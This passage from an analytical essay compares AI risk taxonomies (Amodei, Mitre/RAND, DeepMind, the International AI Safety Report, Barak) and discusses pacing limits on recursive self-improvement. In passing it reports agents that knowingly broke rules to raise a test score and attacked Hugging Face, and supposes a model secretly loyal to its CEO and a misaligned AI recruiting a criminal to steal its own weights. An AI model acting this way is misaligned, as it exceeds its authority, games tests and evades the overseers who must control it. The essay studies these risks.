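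Amodei's November proposals would turn much of this into law. As Parekh summarises them, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. This would provide some of the enforcement that Karpf found missing in September. Companies could proceed with a model above certain levels of capability only if its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

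The most novel proposal would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. If each generation has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the AI researchers work. Anthropic's own 14-day wait allows up to 26. The rule therefore restricts companies most when self-improvement is fastest. But companies could keep using older models during the wait, and they might avoid it altogether by making many improvements too small to count as significant.

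Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its wait. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped it move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait for each AI generation hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI is six generations from escaping human control, these waits would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do.

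In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

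### Barak's doubts about buying time

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak considers three reasons for a pause: safety research could catch up, society could adapt, and companies and countries could stop racing. He finds the first most convincing. He doubts that governments would use the time well if they respond to AI as slowly as they have to climate change. The AI Act gives some support to this view. More than four years after proposing the law, the Commission proposed postponing the law's duties, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

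A pause might not end the race either. If companies could keep selling existing models, they might compete even harder for customers before development resumed. Countries might do as much research as the agreed limit allowed. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and a company might disguise training as the ordinary running of a model. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Barak still wants research into verification, and would keep a verified pause as an option.

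Amodei's pacing plan partly avoids Barak's main doubt, because the extra time would go mostly to safety researchers, who already know what they want to study. Workers would benefit less directly, because a limit on self-improvement would not stop employers from replacing junior staff with existing models. But Anthropic's economists think their extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement, so slowing it would make the largest job losses less likely by 2030.

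## Whether the five categories can be kept apart

A speed limit on self-improving AI could reduce both misalignment and economic disruption, two of Amodei's five risks. Other rules reduce one risk but increase another. A company or government that uses his list to decide what to guard against needs to know where the categories overlap and which risks fit none of them. Other researchers have divided much the same dangers differently.

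### Four other lists

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, sorts the dangers by how they would affect national security. Mitre (2025) presented RAND's list to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, and asked what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million excellent programmers at the touch of a button. Such AI might give one country a "wonder weapon", for example a cyberattack that exploits an enemy's weaknesses before the enemy can respond. It might also shift the balance of power as armies adopt it, teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, or act as an independent power. The race to build it might also start a conflict.

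*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) groups risks by the defences they call for, which depend largely on who has bad intentions. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes involve no bad intent, as when an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, so that changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

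The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, uses three categories of risk. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises them as malicious use (intentional harm), malfunctions (systems that fail or operate outside their intended limits) and systemic risks (broader harm to society).

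In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak starts from a bad ending and asks what could have led to it. Two of his five families of scenarios are about power. In one, a few people take over a democracy, and in the other, authoritarian countries gain the upper hand abroad. He acknowledges that the families overlap.

| List | Headings | Sorts mainly by | Leaves out or sets aside |
|---|---|---|---|
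| Amodei | Misalignment, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, indirect effects | Actor, then type of harm | Honest mistakes |
| Mitre | Wonder weapons, shifts in power, weapons for non-experts, AI as an independent actor, instability | Threat to national security | Job losses, coups at home |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Intention, as a guide to defences | Solutions to mistakes and structural risks |
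| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Cause | Separate sections on coups and war |
| Barak | Misuse, misalignment, power concentration, geopolitical shifts, "hot mess" | Outcome, especially who ends up in control | Honest mistakes |

Bengio and colleagues deliberately dropped some subjects that the 2025 edition had covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright, when they narrowed their scope to risks from the most advanced AI. Their coverage of systemic risks has two sections, on the labour market and on human autonomy. An Indian minister's foreword mentions concentration of power, but no section has that title.

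### Causes further back

Years before most of these lists appeared, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that went wrong. The causes often go back much further, and so do the opportunities to prevent the harm.

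Their historical example is the railways of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate how much this mattered. If the interpretation is right, the railways helped cause the war even though they worked as their builders intended and nobody misused them.

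Investigators found that the car in Uber's fatal 2018 self-driving crash had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The crash had at first looked like a simple accident, and commentators had blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure to take risks.

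Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would be much the same if one person had behaved differently. If so, its cause is probably structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Laws and courts can change the incentives for everyone within a country at once, but no authority can do this between countries, so governments have to negotiate.

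Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which makes this way of looking at risks a separate category. The Uber crash shows why that is awkward. One engineer might have prevented that death by leaving the brake on, so under DeepMind's definition the crash was not a structural harm. Yet the same pressure could have led someone else to take a different shortcut. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

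The labels also affect who gets blamed. A commenter on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligence between accident and misuse, since a negligent developer intends no harm but could have prevented it. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" suggests more strongly than "accident" that nobody in particular was at fault. A company that cut corners might prefer to call the result structural. Asking about structural causes in every case, including misuse and accidents, avoids giving companies that excuse.

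### Five cases sorted five ways

The next table sorts five cases under the headings of each list. "At most" means the case fits only a broad or leftover heading.

| Case | Amodei | Mitre | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Barak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model is secretly loyal to its maker's chief executive | Seizing power | None | Misuse and misalignment, or neither | Malicious use | Power concentration |
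| Agents break rules to raise a test score | Misalignment | Independent actor | Misalignment or mistake | Malfunction | Misalignment |
| Voters lose influence as their work loses value | Economic disruption | None | Structural | Systemic | Power concentration |
| Millions of copies carry out an honest government's mistaken order | Indirect effects, at most | None | Mistake or misalignment | Systemic, at most | Hot mess, at most |
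| A country starts a war because it fears a rival's lead | Seizing power or indirect effects | Instability | Structural | Systemic, at most | Hot mess |

The secretly loyal model is hardest to place on DeepMind's list, because Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm that the developer does not intend. If the company's official policy counts as the developer's intention, the chief executive is misusing the model and the model is misaligned. If the chief executive's wishes count, the case is neither misuse nor misalignment. It isn't a structural risk either, since one person's change of mind would prevent it. The definitions work well for a company protecting itself against customers and faulty models, but less well when the danger comes from the company's own leaders.

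Agents that break rules are easier to classify. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that this was outside their assignment, which makes the attack misalignment on DeepMind's definition. If they had thought they were still inside a simulation, it could have been a mistake. The harm to Hugging Face would have been the same, but clearer information might have corrected the mistake. An agent that knows the rules and breaks them needs different training or tighter limits.

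The mistaken order does not clearly belong on any of the lists. Suppose a welfare ministry misreads a new law and orders its staff to stop payments to 10 million families who are entitled to them. If 10,000 officials each process 20 files a day, the work takes 50 days. If complaints lead the ministry to stop after five working days, nine million families keep their payments. Fast AI copies doing the same work might finish before the first complaint arrives.

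Nobody in this story is hostile or wants more power, and the AI does what its users ask. Shah and colleagues could call the result a mistake if the AI doesn't realise that the order is wrong, or misalignment if it does realise and carries on, because it would then knowingly cause harm its developer would not want. Much simpler software has caused something similar. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare, though in that case officials had ignored legal warnings.

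A war begun from fear fits best in Mitre's list, because he includes instability as a problem in itself. The closest Amodei comes to covering it is a footnote, where he writes that differing views about whether nuclear deterrence still works might be destabilising. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain how such a war could start even if every government only wants to defend itself. If AI can find hidden submarines and missiles, a country may escalate first because it fears losing its ability to retaliate, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

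### Power under several headings

Amodei discusses the loss of power under three of the five categories. People could lose it to AI systems (misalignment), to governments that use force (seizure of power), or to a few people so rich that they effectively control policy (economic disruption).

Amodei has a practical reason to separate force from wealth, because limits on surveillance and drone armies address force, while taxes and philanthropy address wealth. But the same company could be dangerous in both ways. Amodei imagines AI, chip and related companies earning about $3 trillion a year, and he worries that data centres already tie the interests of technology companies closely to those of the government. A company with that much money and exclusive access to the best models could buy political influence and help a government repress its opponents. A regulator that looked only at the company's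 wealth, or only at its military contracts, would underestimate the danger.

*All Watched Over* (Barak, 2026), by contrast, treats rule by AI and rule by a few people as two forms of concentrated power. This makes sense from a citizen's point of view, since neither ruler has to listen to citizens. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak says he would not consider either future good even if people were materially well off. But someone trying to prevent these outcomes has to tell them apart, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly would prevent rule by AI but could make rule by its owner easier.

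### Whether pace of change is a category

Pace is only one part of Amodei's catch-all fifth category, and it also matters to two others. He gives it as one reason to expect painful job losses, and it could help the leading country pull further ahead.

Shah and colleagues treat acceleration as a background assumption, not a risk area. They think AI may speed up its own development so much that people have very little time to notice problems and react. They propose having AI do more of the safety work too.

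To see why that might help, suppose a company releases a new model every 12 months, and testers need six months to find a hidden fault. They find it well before the next model comes out. If models come out every three months instead, the company has released two more by the time the testers finish, and may have used the faulty model to help build them. If testing also becomes four times as fast, it takes about six weeks, and the testers again find the fault before the next release.

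In this example, speed increases a risk that already exists. A harmless model would still be harmless if it arrived sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the Cuban missile crisis compressed into 31 hours, but even then the lack of time would have mattered only because there were missiles in Cuba.

Jobs are a partial exception. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5 per cent of an occupation's workers retire each year. The occupation can shrink at that rate without anyone losing a job, as long as employers stop hiring. If it shrinks by 20 per cent in a year, employers have to dismiss about 17.5 per cent of the workforce. So the same total decline can cause many dismissals or none, depending on how fast it happens.

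Pace looks more like a multiplier of the other dangers than a separate category. It still belongs on a list of risks, because its remedies, such as waiting periods and faster legislation, differ from those for any one danger. Amodei's examples of unhealthy dependence on AI and loss of purpose don't depend on speed, so they would fit better under a separate heading.

### What safety frameworks cover

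These distinctions affect what companies promise to do. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they planned to manage the risks of more capable models. Most of these measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to require some of them by law.

The frameworks focus on dangers that a developer can test for in a model. Barak notes that many of them, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, cover catastrophic cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Shah and colleagues say DeepMind uses its framework to prevent misuse. The company tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if it does, adds security and restricts what users can do with it. Their paper leaves out structural risks because addressing many of them would require new norms or institutions,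 which a developer can't easily create.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a similar emphasis. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most advanced models for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks. But the code gives companies much clearer instructions about a model that helps to make a virus than about one that deprives voters of influence.

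This focus is reasonable, though limited. Testing a single model can't show whether unemployment will rise or a rival government will panic, and a company can't be expected to write effective rules against a coup by its own chief executive if that person enforces them. Legislatures, courts and employment ministries have to cover much of what the frameworks leave out. But a government may see a company meet every requirement in its own framework and wrongly conclude that AI risk as a whole has been dealt with.

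### Control, distribution and conflicting remedies

Barak's choice between control and distribution gives another way to sort the risks, by whether a remedy restricts AI or spreads it. On this basis, Amodei is right to keep his two kinds of misuse apart, since restricting the best models may stop a lone terrorist but help a would-be dictator. DeepMind's definition and the international report's "malicious use" can each cover both cases.

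Making AI more obedient has a similar drawback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods of aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants is safer with most users but more dangerous with the few who want to cause harm. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. In the meantime, they recommend making models more robust, using technical controls that don't depend on the model being aligned, and above all governing AI well.

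Protecting privacy can also conflict with preventing misuse. If an AI company keeps no records of what its customers ask, a government can't later search them for its critics, but the company may miss someone who spends weeks planning an attack. Barak proposes letting AI monitors, but not people, read the conversations, under strict rules about what the monitors may report and how long they may keep the data. This could protect both privacy and safety, but it relies on the monitors being honest and on nobody secretly changing their rules. This remedy for misuse would therefore depend on solving misalignment and preventing an abuse of power.

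Barak prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. That would limit the side effects, but it gives priority to dangers that people know how to measure. A company can count how often a model helps with a dangerous biology question much more easily than it can measure how much influence ordinary voters have lost.

### A list as a set of questions

A defender of Amodei's list could reply that it doesn't need clean boundaries. Amodei presents it as a list of what a national security adviser should worry about, and an adviser who considers the same danger twice loses only a little time. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their areas of risk are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Their example is a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help steal its own weights, and they recommend combining the defences against misalignment and misuse.

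This is a good defence of the overlaps. Gaps are more serious, because a danger that none of the questions covers may get no attention. Overlaps can also cause trouble when a government uses the list to divide responsibility. If one agency handles AI companies' wealth and another handles national security, each may assume that the other is watching a company that poses both kinds of risk.

Amodei's adviser could fill the two clearest gaps by also asking what happens if the geniuses faithfully carry out an honest mistake, and what a frightened neighbour might do before the country has harmed anyone.
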